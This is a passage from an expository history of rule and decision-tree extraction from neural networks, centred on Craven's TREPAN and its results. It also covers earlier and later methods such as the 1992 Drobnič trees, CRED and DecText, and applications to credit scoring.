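The figures also imply that TREPAN's trees copied many of the networks' mistakes, at least on the four two-class tasks. On heart disease, the networks misclassified 15.5% of patients, and the trees must have given the same wrong answer for roughly nine out of ten of these. The share was about 85% for Congress and just under 60% for promoters and protein-coding DNA. MofN's rules had reproduced 10% to 31% of the networks' mistakes, though Towell and Shavlik measured this on training examples. A difference in this direction makes sense because MofN retrains its thresholds on the correct answers, which TREPAN does not use.

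Craven and Shavlik presented a smaller study at the 1995 NIPS conference. It covered only four of the tasks and compared TREPAN with the original ID2-of-3. They limited each tree to 15 tests and used at least 1,000 cases to choose each test. Fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%.

The trees' sizes are harder to summarise. Each cell below gives the average number of tests, then the number of mentions of features, with an M-of-N test counting as N mentions:

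| Task | C4.5 | ID2-of-3+ | TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 153.3 / 153.3 | 63.3 / 344.3 | 9.0 / 70.5 |
| Heart disease | 15.5 / 15.5 | 13.0 / 37.2 | 10.7 / 24.4 |
| NETtalk | 87.8 / 87.8 | 137.0 / 258.0 | 26.2 / 68.8 |
| Promoters | 7.0 / 7.0 | 13.2 / 41.3 | 11.7 / 105.5 |
| Telephone faults | 35.0 / 35.0 | 215.0 / 475.5 | 9.5 / 26.3 |
| Congress | 11.2 / 11.2 | 7.1 / 14.5 | 11.5 / 29.7 |

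(For the telephone trees of ID2-of-3+, the thesis also gives a figure of 109.9 mentions, which can't be right for trees with 215 tests.)

Craven argues that TREPAN's trees are generally as comprehensible as the others. The number of tests in the trees supports this on most tasks. When length is measured by the number of mentions, TREPAN's trees were shorter than C4.5's on three tasks and longer on the other three, including promoters, where they were 15 times as long.

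### Which parts of TREPAN mattered

Craven repeated the six experiments with parts of TREPAN removed or replaced. Trees without M-of-N tests usually had lower fidelity than M-of-N trees with the same number of tests. The effect was largest on promoters, where a tree with a single M-of-N test agreed with the network more often than much larger trees with ordinary tests.

Splitting the best leaf first made almost no difference to fidelity compared with growing trees of similar size a whole level at a time. It did give finer control over tree size, because growing by levels allows only trees of 1, 3, 7, 15 or 31 tests. Estimating frequencies again at lower nodes made no visible difference either.

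The invented cases improved fidelity on only some problems. When TREPAN used only the training examples, fidelity was clearly lower on heart disease, NETtalk and promoters, and about the same on protein-coding DNA and Congress, but on telephone faults it rose from 89.3% to over 95%. Many features of a telephone line depend on each other, so drawing their values separately produced combinations that real lines don't have. TREPAN then used its limited number of tests to describe how the networks classified these unreal lines.

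More queries don't necessarily give a better description of how a network treats real cases. Craven suggested using knowledge of the field to model how features depend on each other, or querying the network with real, unclassified cases, which were plentiful in molecular biology.

### Two networks from other researchers

Craven also applied TREPAN to two networks that their creators had trained without rule extraction in mind. Andreas Weigend and colleagues had trained the first to predict the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. Its 69 inputs included interest rates and currency futures, and 20 of them remained connected after training. The network predicted the size of the next day's change, but TREPAN described only whether it predicted a rise or a fall.

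| Method | Accuracy on 216 test days |
|---|---|
| Network | 61.6% |
| TREPAN | 60.6% |
| ID2-of-3+ | 59.3% |
| C4.5 | 52.8% |
| Same direction as the day before | 52.8% |

The tree and the network differ by about two correctly predicted days, and none of the differences in the table is significant at the 5% level. *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, an article on the experiment, states that the tree "equals" the network in accuracy, which is fair for a test of this size. The tree was much smaller than the other trees, with five tests and 14 mentions, against 103 tests for C4.5.

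The tree agreed with the network on only about 80% of days after the first test, and this fidelity barely improved as TREPAN added more tests. They therefore disagreed on roughly 43 of the 216 days, and each was right on about half of those.

Craven still thought that the tree captured the main structure of the network, because trading on the predictions of either would have earned a similar profit. The best directly learned tree would have earned about ten percentage points less. Craven attributed the disagreements between the extracted tree and the network to the network often predicting a change close to zero, where a tiny difference turns a rise into a fall. If so, most of the disagreements were on days when the network made no strong prediction for the tree to copy.

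The second network provided better evidence for this idea. Robert Crites and Andrew Barto had trained it to control the elevators in a simulated ten-storey building with four cars. As a car approached a floor, the network estimated the long-term value of stopping and of continuing, based on how long passengers would have to wait, and chose the better option. It controlled the elevators better than the best existing programs.

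TREPAN learned from 16,623 of the network's decisions, recorded over 30 simulated hours in which all passengers were going down. The resulting tree had four tests, with 14 mentions of input features. It agreed with the network on 89.4% of new decisions with the same kind of traffic. Agreement was slightly higher on traffic that was not in the training data, at 90.8% when some passengers were going up and 91.9% with twice as many going up.

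Craven plotted the network's two estimates for a random sample of decisions. Where the tree and the network disagreed, the estimates were nearly always close, meaning that the network rated the options about equally good. When the estimates clearly differed, the tree almost always agreed with the network. Craven suggested adding a third class, "either", for decisions where the estimates were close.

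Craven doesn't report how often the network chose to continue, so we can't compare these fidelity figures with the score of a tree that always continued. The thesis also has no trial in which the tree controlled the elevators. Every decision affects where the cars are next, so a tree that disagrees with the network one time in ten could put the cars in situations the network would have avoided, and passengers might wait longer.

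### Short trees that are hard to read

Craven measures comprehensibility only by size, but the trees printed in his thesis show that a small tree can still be hard to understand. One tree for protein-coding DNA has only two tests. Its features record whether each of the 64 possible three-letter combinations of DNA bases occurs in a sequence. The first test requires at least 11 of 13 conditions, such as "tat is present" or "ccc is absent". The tree classifies a sequence that fails this test as non-coding. A sequence that passes goes to the second test, which has 28 conditions. If at least 14 of them hold, the tree classifies the sequence as non-coding, and otherwise as coding.

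Expressing "14 of 28" would take 40,116,600 ordinary conjunctive rules. The M-of-N form is shorter, but a reader can't picture the cases it covers.

Parts of the tree make sense to a biologist. Three conditions in the first test require that taa, tag and tga be absent. These words mark the end of a protein, so they shouldn't occur inside a coding stretch. But the test allows any two conditions to fail, so a sequence containing one of these words can still count as coding. The tree doesn't show whether the network makes the same mistake or TREPAN introduced it.

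The printed heart-disease tree is more useful. Its first test classifies a patient as healthy if at least 4 of 10 conditions hold. Most are unsurprising, such as no chest pain during exercise, but one is high fasting blood sugar. A doctor would want to know why high blood sugar counts in a patient's favour. The network could have learned this from a chance pattern in the 303 patients' data, or TREPAN's search could have introduced it. One could easily check by changing only the blood sugar in real patients' records and running the network again.

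Extraction is meant to make this kind of discovery possible, but the experiments did not show whether readers make such discoveries, because no doctors or biologists took part.

### Speed and fidelity

The evidence that TREPAN scales well is stronger for running time than for the readability of its results. Craven showed that the time needed to split a leaf grows at most in proportion to m²n³v², where m is the number of cases, n the number of features and v the largest number of values any feature can take. Doubling the number of features multiplies this limit by eight, but squares the number of possible conjunctive rules. The number of hidden units affects running time only through how long the network takes to compute an output.

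The method was fast, but it could still describe a network poorly. On the promoter and telephone-fault problems, fidelity hardly improved as the trees grew. Craven attributed the promoter result to the networks giving weight to many of the 57 positions in a sequence, because a tree needs many tests to combine that much evidence.

The fidelity figures also mainly reflect typical cases, and TREPAN's scoring rule gives rare ones low priority, which is a drawback for anyone more interested in them. Suppose one case in 1,000 reaches a certain leaf, and the tree disagrees with the network on every such case. That leaf scores 0.001. A leaf that 30% of cases reach, with 99% fidelity, scores 0.003, so TREPAN splits it first. If the tree reaches its size limit before TREPAN splits the rare leaf, the leaf will still disagree with the network on every case, but this lowers overall fidelity by only 0.1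 percentage points.

Craven considered drawing cases evenly from all possible inputs instead, and thought this reasonable for someone who wants the tree to be equally faithful everywhere. When he tried it, the trees were considerably less faithful on real test cases for heart disease, NETtalk and telephone faults, because TREPAN used up its splits on combinations of inputs that rarely occur.

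## Why rules were extracted before trees

Programs that learn decision trees are older than rule extraction. CART, by Leo Breiman and three colleagues, dates from 1984, and Ross Quinlan's standard paper on ID3, the forerunner of C4.5, from 1986. The references in Towell and colleagues' 1991 paper show that by 1989 researchers were comparing how well tree learners and backpropagation predicted on the same data. Any of them could have produced a tree describing the network by replacing the correct classes in the training data with the network's predictions and running ID3 again. Yet researchers first extracted rules from networks in 1988, and TREPAN, the first well-known method for extracting trees, did not appear until November 1995.

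None of the researchers who extracted rules in 1988 seems to have explained why they didn't extract trees, so any answer is partly guesswork. Rules most likely came first because most early researchers started from a network's weights. A unit's weights translate almost directly into rules, whereas a tree-learning program needs cases. Trees became an obvious choice after Craven and Shavlik began treating extraction as learning from cases in 1994.

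### A tree from 1992

Drobnič, Križman and Korenjak extracted decision trees from a neural network in *Explanation of Neural Network Classification* (1992), three years before the date usually given for the first extracted tree. Their network had a single layer, in which each unit stored a typical case and its class. It gave a new case the class of the unit with the closest stored values. During training, if the nearest unit had the right class, the algorithm moved that unit's values a fifth of the way towards the training example. Otherwise, it added the example as a new unit.

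Their data described 112 patients after coronary bypass surgery, with 30 measurements each. The task was to classify the condition of each patient's arteries as improved, deteriorated or unchanged. Ten times, they randomly split the patients into 80 for training and 32 for testing. They then gave the units' stored values to Assistant Professional, a program based on ID3, as if each unit were a patient.

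| Model | Average size | Accuracy on test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 15.3 units | 79.7% |
| Tree grown from the network | 2.6 leaves | 84.4% |
| Tree grown from the patients | 9.4 leaves | 88.1% |

The trees extracted from the network were tiny, partly because on average 12.6 of the 15.3 units belonged to the same class. Drobnič and colleagues didn't measure fidelity, but the gap in accuracy means that the tree and the network disagreed on at least 4.7% of test patients. Trees grown directly from the patient data were the most accurate of all, so the network had no accuracy advantage that extraction could preserve.

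This method can't work on an ordinary multilayer network, because a tree learner can't use a hidden unit's weights as a case. But the paper also mentions two alternatives that can: relabelling the training examples with the network's answers, or inventing examples and having the network classify them. TREPAN later did both. Drobnič and colleagues cite the 1991 paper by Towell and colleagues for recent proposals of this kind, but that paper extracts M-of-N rules from weights and describes neither idea, so the origin of the two ideas isn't clear.

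Hardly anyone seems to have noticed the 1992 trees of Drobnič and colleagues. Baron's *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (1994) surveys internal representations, rules, automata and sensitivity analysis (measuring how strongly each input affects the output), but has no section on trees. The TREPAN paper doesn't cite the 1992 work. Craven calls TREPAN novel because it treats extraction as a learning task. This is a bit too strong, since Drobnič and colleagues had already given the contents of a network to a learning program. TREPAN still seems to be the first published method for growing a tree from an ordinary multilayer network.

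### Why Craven changed from rules to trees

The only first-hand explanation of a change from rules to trees is in Craven's thesis, which gives two drawbacks of rules.

A set of rules can leave gaps, as in a method by Saito and Nakano for numerical inputs, which Baron describes. Suppose a network gives class 1 when x + y is below 1, and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The method starts from a training example, say x = 0.2 and y = 0.2. It varies x alone and finds that the class stays the same up to 0.8, then does the same for y. This gives the rule "if x and y are both below 0.8, then 1", which is wrong at x = 0.7 and y = 0.7. The method therefore cuts away the region around any training example that the rule misclassifies. It then repeats the process from a class 1 example that no rule covers, until none are left. Parts of the class 1 region that contain no training examples may never get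 a rule.

Craven points out that such gaps become harder to find as the number of rules grows. The rule "if x1 and not-x2" doesn't cover an input if x1 is false or x2 is true. Finding a gap means finding an input that meets a condition like this for every rule, which is the satisfiability problem. Random testing works well while the gaps are large. Thrun's 10,000 rules for the robot arm left 15.6% of positions uncovered, so finding a gap would take six or seven random positions on average. If the rules covered 99.9% of positions, it would take about 1,000.

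A tree has no gaps because every input ends up at some leaf. The program only has to find the leaves where the tree and the network often disagree, which Craven considers a much simpler problem.

A default such as "otherwise class 0" also covers the inputs that a rule set misses, and NeuroRule had one. But to check how faithful the default is to the network, a program needs inputs that no rule covers, so it faces the same problem. In a tree, the path to a leaf defines exactly which inputs reach it, and TREPAN can generate as many of them as it needs.

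The other drawback was a lack of control over the balance between size and fidelity. TREPAN provides this control by adding one test at a time, although Craven admits that this depends partly on splitting the most promising leaf first. A program could also add rules one at a time, but a short list would leave large gaps or rely heavily on its default.

These reasons explain why Craven switched from extracting rules to extracting trees between 1994 and 1995, but they can't explain why researchers chose rules in 1988, when nobody had yet spent years working with extracted rules.

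### Counting rules and leaves

Towell and Shavlik note that if units are either on or off, each hidden or output unit can be read as a Boolean rule. This probably made rules the natural choice for anyone working from a network's weights, though that is an inference.

If a unit turns on when at least 3 of its 5 inputs are true, describing it takes C(5, 3) = 10 conjunctive rules, one for each group of three inputs. None of these rules can be dropped. In general, "at least m of n" takes C(n, m) conjunctive rules.

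A tree that tests one input at a time can stop as soon as it has found three true inputs or three false ones. The leaves for class 1 are the paths that end with the third true input:

- no false inputs before it: 1 path
- one false input before it: 3 paths
- two false inputs before it: 6 paths

That makes 10 leaves for class 1. By symmetry there are another 10 for class 0, so the tree has 20 leaves. The order of the tests doesn't matter, because the answer depends only on how many inputs are true.

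The general case works the same way. A path to class 1 ends with the m-th true input, after k false ones, where k is at most n − m. The false inputs can fall anywhere among the first m − 1 + k tests, which gives C(m − 1 + k, k) paths. Adding these up for k from 0 to n − m gives C(n, m), the same as the number of rules. A path to class 0 ends with false input number n − m + 1, and the same argument gives C(n, m − 1) of those. The total is

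C(n, m) + C(n, m − 1) = C(n + 1, m).

| Condition | Conjunctive rules | Leaves, testing one input at a time | M-of-N tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| 5 of 10 | 252 | 462 | 1 |
| 10 of 20 | 184,756 | 352,716 | 1 |

Size alone was not much of a reason to prefer rules. In most of these rows, the tree has about twice as many leaves as there are rules, but the extra leaves describe class 0, which the rules leave to a default. The tree for "3 of 5" also has only 19 tests, while the ten rules have 30 conditions in total.

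Rules are easier to derive from the weights than trees are. A tree also needs an order for its tests, and if five inputs have equal weights, there is no reason to test one before another. Combining units is easier with rules too, because with trees a program would have to copy a hidden unit's whole tree into every place where the output unit's tree tests that unit.

M-of-N tests solve the size problem for both rules and trees. ID2-of-3 introduced them into trees only in 1991, so before then only a very large tree could describe a unit that counts evidence. This fits the late arrival of trees fairly well. However, Towell and Shavlik cited ID2-of-3 in 1993 to support using M-of-N conditions in rules, so Shavlik knew about trees with M-of-N tests at least two years before TREPAN. Craven's experiments also showed that trees with ordinary tests could be reasonably faithful on some problems.

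### Expert systems and knowledge-based networks

The first extraction methods probably produced rules partly because they were meant for expert systems, which ran on rules. Ultsch, Halmans and Mantyk's *CONKAT* connected a neural network directly to a rule-based expert system and included a rule generator.

But builders of expert systems could use trees as well. Drobnič and colleagues write that the main advantage of tree and rule learners is that they produce knowledge in a form suitable for expert systems. For ID3, they cite Quinlan's 1979 chapter in *Expert Systems in the Microelectronic Age*. The chapter's title begins "Discovering Rules by Induction", although ID3 learns trees. So the demand from expert systems was for if-then knowledge in general, and it can't fully explain why nobody obtained that knowledge by extracting a tree.

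Gallant had a more specific reason to avoid trees, though he may not have thought of it in these terms. MACIE accepted facts in any order and could draw a conclusion before it had all of them. A tree starts with the test at its root, and a user who can't answer it can't continue, even if the other facts are enough to reach a conclusion. A rule made from the facts the user has entered doesn't have this problem.

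KBANN, a system from Wisconsin, built its networks from rules, so people could compare the extracted rules with the originals. A tree would not have corresponded to the original rules in this way. This is a good explanation for why Towell and Shavlik extracted rules in the early 1990s, but their work came too late to influence the researchers of 1988.

### Finding enough cases

Trees may also have come later because researchers first had to learn to query networks. Few cases reach the nodes deep in a tree, a shortage that Craven and Shavlik solved by querying the network.

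The dates don't support very well the explanation that trees came later because researchers first needed the idea of querying a network. Valiant had published a theory of learning with queries in 1984, and Saito and Nakano were already testing rules by running the network on chosen inputs in 1988. Craven's experiments also showed that invented cases weren't always necessary. Drobnič and colleagues extracted trees using about 15 cases, although the trees had only one or two tests.

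The tools for extracting a tree therefore existed by 1988, but researchers seem to have lacked a reason to see the network as a source of training data. Craven and Shavlik's 1994 paper treated it as one but still produced rules, and trees followed a year later. The 1992 trees also fit this explanation, because the network's weights were themselves cases that a tree learner could use. Saito and Nakano's work fits less well, since they ran cases through the network and still looked for rules. The link with expert systems probably explains their choice better.

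### From trees to networks

Researchers knew that trees and networks were related, because several had turned trees into networks. In 1987 Sun, Lee and Chen, in *A Novel Net that Learns Sequential Decision Process*, described a network that formed automatically and made its decisions according to a tree of learned attributes. Sethi (1990), in *Entropy nets*, used decision trees to design networks with far fewer connections than usual. In 1991 Brent, in *Fast Training Algorithms for Multi-layer Neural Nets*, called building a network from a tree "by no means new".

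Brent's version works as follows:

1. The first hidden layer has one threshold unit for each test in the tree.
2. The second hidden layer has one unit for each leaf, which turns on if all the tests on the path have the right result.
3. The output layer has one unit for each class, which turns on if any leaf of that class is on.

The seven-leaf tree for the five-input unit becomes a network with six units in the first hidden layer and seven in the second. One of the tree's leaves requires x1 and x2 to be true and x3 and x5 to be false. The matching unit turns on when x1 + x2 − x3 − x5 − 1.5 is above zero, which happens only for that combination.

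Growing a tree first was meant to make neural networks easier to train. Backpropagation adjusts all the weights at once, and the number of hidden units has to be chosen beforehand. Growing a tree sets that number automatically and fits one test at a time, using fewer cases as the tree gets deeper. Brent estimated that this would be faster by a factor of about t²/log t for a balanced tree with t tests. The network built from the tree could then serve as a starting point for backpropagation.

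Such a network is easy to turn back into a tree because each unit corresponds to a test or a leaf. Ordinary training doesn't produce a layer of leaves, so this conversion fails on most networks. Even in Brent's networks, each test can be a weighted sum of all the inputs, which is much harder to read than a test of a single input.

Even Sethi, who had turned trees into networks, chose rules when later working on extraction. The TREPAN paper cites a method for extracting diagnostic rules that Sethi published with two colleagues in 1993.

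### How much difference the choice makes

Every decision tree can be rewritten as a set of rules, so there may be little to explain about why rules were extracted first. Craven accepts that, for this reason, the distinction between trees and rules may not seem important.

Converting rules into a tree is much harder than converting a tree into rules. Suppose a network has 20 inputs, grouped into ten pairs, and outputs class 1 if both inputs in at least one pair are true. Ten short rules, one for each pair, describe it completely. A tree that tests one input at a time can conclude class 0 only after finding a false input in every pair. There are 2^10 = 1,024 cases with exactly one false input in each pair. Any two of these cases differ in which input is false in some pair, so they can't share a leaf. The tree therefore needs at least 1,024 leaves for class 0 alone.

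M-of-N tests make this tree much smaller. The test "2 of {x1, x2}" checks a whole pair at once, so ten tests and eleven leaves are enough. Each test then corresponds to one rule, and the tree is a list of rules to try in order. TREPAN can't do this for every set of rules, because it never uses the same feature in two M-of-N tests on one path. For example, the three conjunctive rules for the five-input unit all include x1, so TREPAN can't test them one after another.

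## Many methods, use in finance and medicine, and decline, 1995 to 2013

Much more work on rule extraction soon followed TREPAN. In December 1995, a month after TREPAN appeared, Andrews and two colleagues in Queensland published a survey that gave the field a common vocabulary. They warned that neural networks might never reach their full potential without some way of explaining their answers. The publisher's page lists 966 works that cite the survey. Two workshops on rule extraction were held in 1996, one at NIPS, a leading conference on neural networks, and one in Brighton.

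### Five criteria for comparing methods

The survey compares methods on five criteria. The table applies them to MofN and TREPAN:

| Criterion | MofN | TREPAN |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the rules | M-of-N rules or weighted sums | Tree with M-of-N tests |
| Translucency (how far the method looks inside the network) | Reads the weights of each unit | Uses only the network's answers |
| Portability (which networks it works on) | Needs weights that form clusters | Works on any classifier |
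| Quality, here fidelity on promoters | 99% on training examples | 89.1% on test cases |
| Complexity (how running time grows) | About the cube of the links into a unit | At most the cube of the number of features, for each split |

The two fidelity figures don't show which method is more faithful, because they come from different sets of promoters and only TREPAN's is for new cases. Researchers now agreed on categories for reporting their results but still ran different experiments.

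The quality of extracted rules has four parts: accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Rules are consistent if extraction gives the same classifications after the network is retrained, for example from different random starting weights. Poor consistency can come from differences between the networks as well as from the extraction method. Suppose two networks disagree on 10% of cases, and each set of rules disagrees with its own network on 5%. The two sets of rules could then disagree on up to 20% of cases, with half of that coming from the networks.

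In 1998 Tickle and colleagues extended the scheme to recurrent networks. They wrote that the field had until recently been "a disparate collection of empirical results", and called for a consistent theory.

The lack of theory mattered in practice, because a plausible shortcut could produce wrong rules. RULENEG, from the same Queensland group, is an example. According to Duch's summary in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, it takes a case that its existing rules get wrong and flips each input in turn. An input becomes a condition of the new rule only if flipping it changes the network's answer.

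The five-input unit outputs 1 when x1 and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not-x5} are true. If RULENEG starts from a case where x1, x2 and x3 are true and the other inputs are false, flipping x1 changes the output to 0. Flipping any other single input leaves the output at 1, because at least two of the three remaining conditions still hold. RULENEG therefore produces the rule "if x1, then 1", which is wrong for 8 of the 16 inputs it covers. It restores each input before testing the next, so it doesn't detect that switching off both x2 and x3 would change the output to 0. Angluin's algorithm avoids this mistake by leaving each dropped input switched off while it tests the next one.

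### Trees after TREPAN

Craven had found that TREPAN's invented cases could lower fidelity when they combined values that never occur together. *ANN-DT* (Schmitz, Aldrich and Gouws, 1999) instead generated cases by interpolating between training cases. If two patients have blood pressures of 120/80 and 140/90, a case halfway between them has 130/85. Drawing the two numbers separately could give 90/110, which is impossible because the first number is always higher. But interpolated cases stay close to the training data, so the tree may be a poor guide to how the network treats unusual cases.

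ANN-DT also works on networks that predict a number. TREPAN had to reduce the exchange-rate network's predictions to "rise" or "fall", whereas ANN-DT could also have described the size of the predicted change.

ANN-DT can choose tests by the standard criterion for numerical predictions, which is to make the outputs within each branch vary as little as possible. This criterion can miss inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of x and y is above 0.5, and both are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Splitting on x at 0.5 leaves an even mixture of 0s and 1s on both sides, so x looks useless, and so does y. Schmitz and colleagues therefore tried a second criterion, which measures how strongly the network's output varies as an input varies. Moving x across 0.5 changes the output whatever y is, so a measure of this kind can detect that x matters. They report that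 the second criterion had significant benefits in certain cases. In three case studies, ANN-DT compared favourably with CART, which learns trees directly from data.

In *Extracting decision trees from trained neural networks*, Krishnan and colleagues (1999) queried the network using a genetic algorithm to find informative, representative inputs, called prototypes. The algorithm starts with a set of candidate inputs, keeps the ones that score best, and combines and alters them to produce new candidates. The researchers then selected some of the prototypes and used ID3 or C5.0 (the successor to C4.5) to learn a tree from them. Drobnič and colleagues had done something similar in 1992, but their network already stored typical cases, so they didn't have to search for any.

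Using only a few prototypes can produce a small tree, but they may locate the boundary between classes only roughly. Suppose a network switches from class 0 to class 1 at x = 0.3, and the prototypes are at 0.1 and 0.9. A tree learner that cuts halfway between them will choose 0.5, and the tree will disagree with the network on every case from 0.3 to 0.5.

Olcay Boz argued in *Extracting decision trees from trained neural networks* (2002), which has the same title as Krishnan's paper, that TREPAN's M-of-N tests suit only M-of-N problems and can make trees for ordinary problems very complex. Boz's method, DecText, extracts trees with ordinary tests like those of C4.5. Craven's results partly support Boz's objection. Some of TREPAN's M-of-N tests were very hard to read, but trees without such tests usually had lower fidelity.

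DecText prunes a tree to find the simplest version with the highest fidelity, which can give a different tree from pruning for accuracy. If the network wrongly classifies a small group of patients, a branch that copies the mistake raises fidelity but lowers accuracy. Pruning for accuracy would tend to cut this branch, although it could be the most useful part of the tree for someone looking for faults in the network.

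ExTree, published in 2004, stayed closer to TREPAN, inventing and relabelling cases in much the same way. In *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, Dancey (2008) evaluated ExTree and related methods on 16 standard datasets and concluded that they could extract trees that were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data and still had high fidelity. This evidence is useful because Craven had deliberately chosen tasks on which networks beat trees.

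Dancey also tried putting a logistic regression in each leaf instead of a fixed class, which helps with slanted boundaries. If the class depends on whether x + y is above 1, a tree that tests one input at a time has to approximate the boundary with a staircase, while one logistic regression fits it exactly. But a logistic regression is mathematically the same as a single logistic unit, so the leaves still contain the weighted sums of inputs that a reader might have wanted to avoid.

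### CRED: trees inside the network

Like TREPAN, all of these methods describe how the network's outputs depend on its inputs, not what its hidden units do. CRED (2001), by Makoto Sato and Hiroshi Tsukimoto, instead uses decision trees to describe the hidden units of a network with one hidden layer. *DeepRED*, by Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016), explains CRED with a small example and extends it to deep networks.

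In the first stage, CRED runs the training cases through the network and records the activations of the hidden units. C4.5 then learns a tree that predicts the class from these activations. In the example, the tree gives class 1 if hidden unit h2 is above 0.5 and h1 is at most 0.6.

In the second stage, C4.5 learns a new tree for each of these tests, using the network's inputs. For "h2 is above 0.5", the tree in the example gives three rules:

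- i0 is above 0.5
- i0 is at most 0.5 and i1 is a
- i0 is at most 0.5 and i1 is b

The other test, "h1 is at most 0.6", needs its own tree. Suppose this gives two rules: either i0 is at most 0.8, or i0 is above 0.8 and i1 is c. CRED then merges the stages by replacing each test on a hidden unit with the rules for it. Three rules for one test and two for the other make six combinations:

| Rule for h2 | Rule for h1 | Merged condition for class 1 |
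|---|---|---|
| i0 > 0.5 | i0 ≤ 0.8 | i0 between 0.5 and 0.8 |
| i0 > 0.5 | i0 > 0.8, i1 = c | i0 > 0.8, i1 = c |
| i0 ≤ 0.5, i1 = a | i0 ≤ 0.8 | i0 ≤ 0.5, i1 = a |
| i0 ≤ 0.5, i1 = a | i0 > 0.8, i1 = c | impossible |
| i0 ≤ 0.5, i1 = b | i0 ≤ 0.8 | i0 ≤ 0.5, i1 = b |
| i0 ≤ 0.5, i1 = b | i0 > 0.8, i1 = c | impossible |

Four rules remain, and they mention only inputs.

CRED doesn't need hidden units to be fully on or off, because C4.5 can split their activations at any value. When the five-input unit fed an output unit, rules that treated it as on or off were wrong on 6 of 32 inputs, because the output unit turns on only if the hidden activation is above 0.8. Given all 32 inputs, C4.5 would split between the activations of 0.73 and 0.99. The second stage would then produce the rule that the activation is above the split only when x1, x2 and x3 are true and x5 is false, which is correct for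 every input.

The merging step can take a lot of computation. If a rule contains five tests on hidden units, and each test has ten rules of its own, merging produces 100,000 combinations. Errors can also add up. If the first tree disagrees with the network on 3% of cases, and the trees for four hidden tests are each wrong on 2%, the merged rules could disagree with the network on up to 11%. A tree grown directly from the network's answers can introduce errors at only one stage, but it can't show what any hidden unit contributes.

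### Deciding who gets a loan

Rule extraction suited banks because they decide on thousands of similar loan applications and may have to explain their decisions. Lenders in the United States must give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them they can request the reasons. In *Building Credit-Risk Evaluation Expert Systems Using Neural Network Rule Extraction*, Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2001) suggested that extracted rules could help experts explain why a neural network made a particular decision.

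Baesens and colleagues compared four methods on three real sets of credit data, using each set both with its original numbers and with the numbers divided into ranges. The methods were TREPAN; NeuroRule, which prunes a network before extracting rules; NeuroLinear, which produces rules about weighted sums of inputs; and Nefclass, which produces fuzzy rules. They found that NeuroLinear, NeuroRule and TREPAN gave very concise rules or trees that predicted well compared with standard methods. They published a fuller account in *Management Science* as *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation* (2003).

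One of the three datasets was German credit, a public set of 1,000 applicants, of whom 700 were good risks. Approving everyone would be right 70% of the time, so a method with 75% accuracy is only five percentage points better. Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, although a bad loan usually costs more than a lost customer. In the dataset's documentation, accepting a bad applicant costs five times as much as rejecting a good one. Approving everyone would therefore cost 300 × 5 = 1,500 and rejecting everyone would cost 700, even though rejecting everyone is right only 30% of the time. A bank would want to know which mistakes the rules make, as well as how many.

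Credit data also mix categories, such as home ownership, with numbers, such as income. Setiono, Baesens and Mues designed Re-RX (2008) for such data. It first builds rules from the categories alone, then adds the numbers only where those rules make too many mistakes.

### Tables, diagrams and a test with readers

Baesens and colleagues turned the extracted rules into decision tables, which list the possible combinations of conditions with a decision for each. Suppose a set of rules refuses an applicant who has no savings and wants a loan for over two years, refuses one who has no savings and no home, and accepts everyone else. As a table, this becomes:

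| Savings | Length of loan | Owns a home | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | Either | Accept |
| No | Over two years | Either | Refuse |
| No | Two years or less | Yes | Accept |
| No | Two years or less | No | Refuse |

Every applicant matches exactly one row of the table. In a list of rules, an applicant with no savings, no home and a three-year loan matches both reasons for refusal. Readers can easily overlook a contradiction or a gap in such a list, but a table makes it obvious. A full table with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 rows before any are merged, so the format works best when extraction has already removed most of the inputs.

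Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004), in *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, also proposed decision diagrams. These resemble trees, but their branches can rejoin when the remaining question is the same. This lets diagrams compactly express conditions that count true inputs, without using M-of-N tests. For the condition "at least 10 of 20 inputs are true", a tree that tests one input at a time needs 352,716 leaves. A diagram needs only 110 tests (10 × 11) and two endpoints, because paths can merge when they have the same numbers of true and false inputs so far.

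In 2011 Huysmans and four colleagues tested which format people understand best. They asked participants to solve problems using decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules and rules about weighted sums, and measured the participants' accuracy, speed and confidence. Decision tables did significantly better on all three measures, and participants also found them easiest to use. Larger models led to slower and less accurate answers.

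This result gives some support to Craven's use of size as a measure of comprehensibility. Format also matters, because the same decisions were easier to work with in one format than in another. The experiment doesn't settle whether extraction helps people understand a network, because answering questions about a given model, as participants did, is different from noticing that a rule makes no medical or financial sense.

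In medicine, tests with expert readers remained uncommon. *Interpretability in the medical field* (2022) reviewed 179 articles from 1994 to 2020. It found that neural networks were the black-box models researchers most often tried to explain, and rules and similar descriptions of the whole model were the most common explanations. Most evaluations measured accuracy, fidelity or the number of rules, and the review strongly recommended involving physicians.

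### Two goals that can conflict

By 2004 researchers were usually trying to maximise both accuracy and fidelity. In *Rule Extraction*, Zhou (2004) pointed out that this is sometimes impossible. If the network misclassifies a case, the rules can copy the mistake, which lowers their accuracy, or correct it, which lowers their fidelity. Zhou had encountered this problem with a method that could be configured to give either high fidelity and moderate accuracy or high accuracy and moderate fidelity.

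Zhou's solution was to separate two goals. Someone who wants an accurate and readable model is extracting rules *using* a neural network and should ignore fidelity. Someone who wants to understand a particular network is extracting rules *for* it and should ignore the rules' accuracy. In the second case, rules more accurate than the network are a bad sign, because they can't be showing how the network works.

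Zhou's dilemma between fidelity and accuracy is real in principle, but the conflict is often small. In Craven's thesis, the promoter networks and TREPAN's trees disagreed on 10.9% of test cases, and their accuracy figures imply that the networks were right in roughly two-thirds of these. Copying the networks in those cases would have improved both fidelity and accuracy, so the dilemma applies only to the other third.

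The conflict becomes serious when the rules are much more accurate than the network. If the network is right on 80% of cases and the rules on 90%, fidelity can't exceed 90%. Zhou cites six studies, including Towell and Shavlik's, in which extracted rules generalised better than the network, so this wasn't rare.

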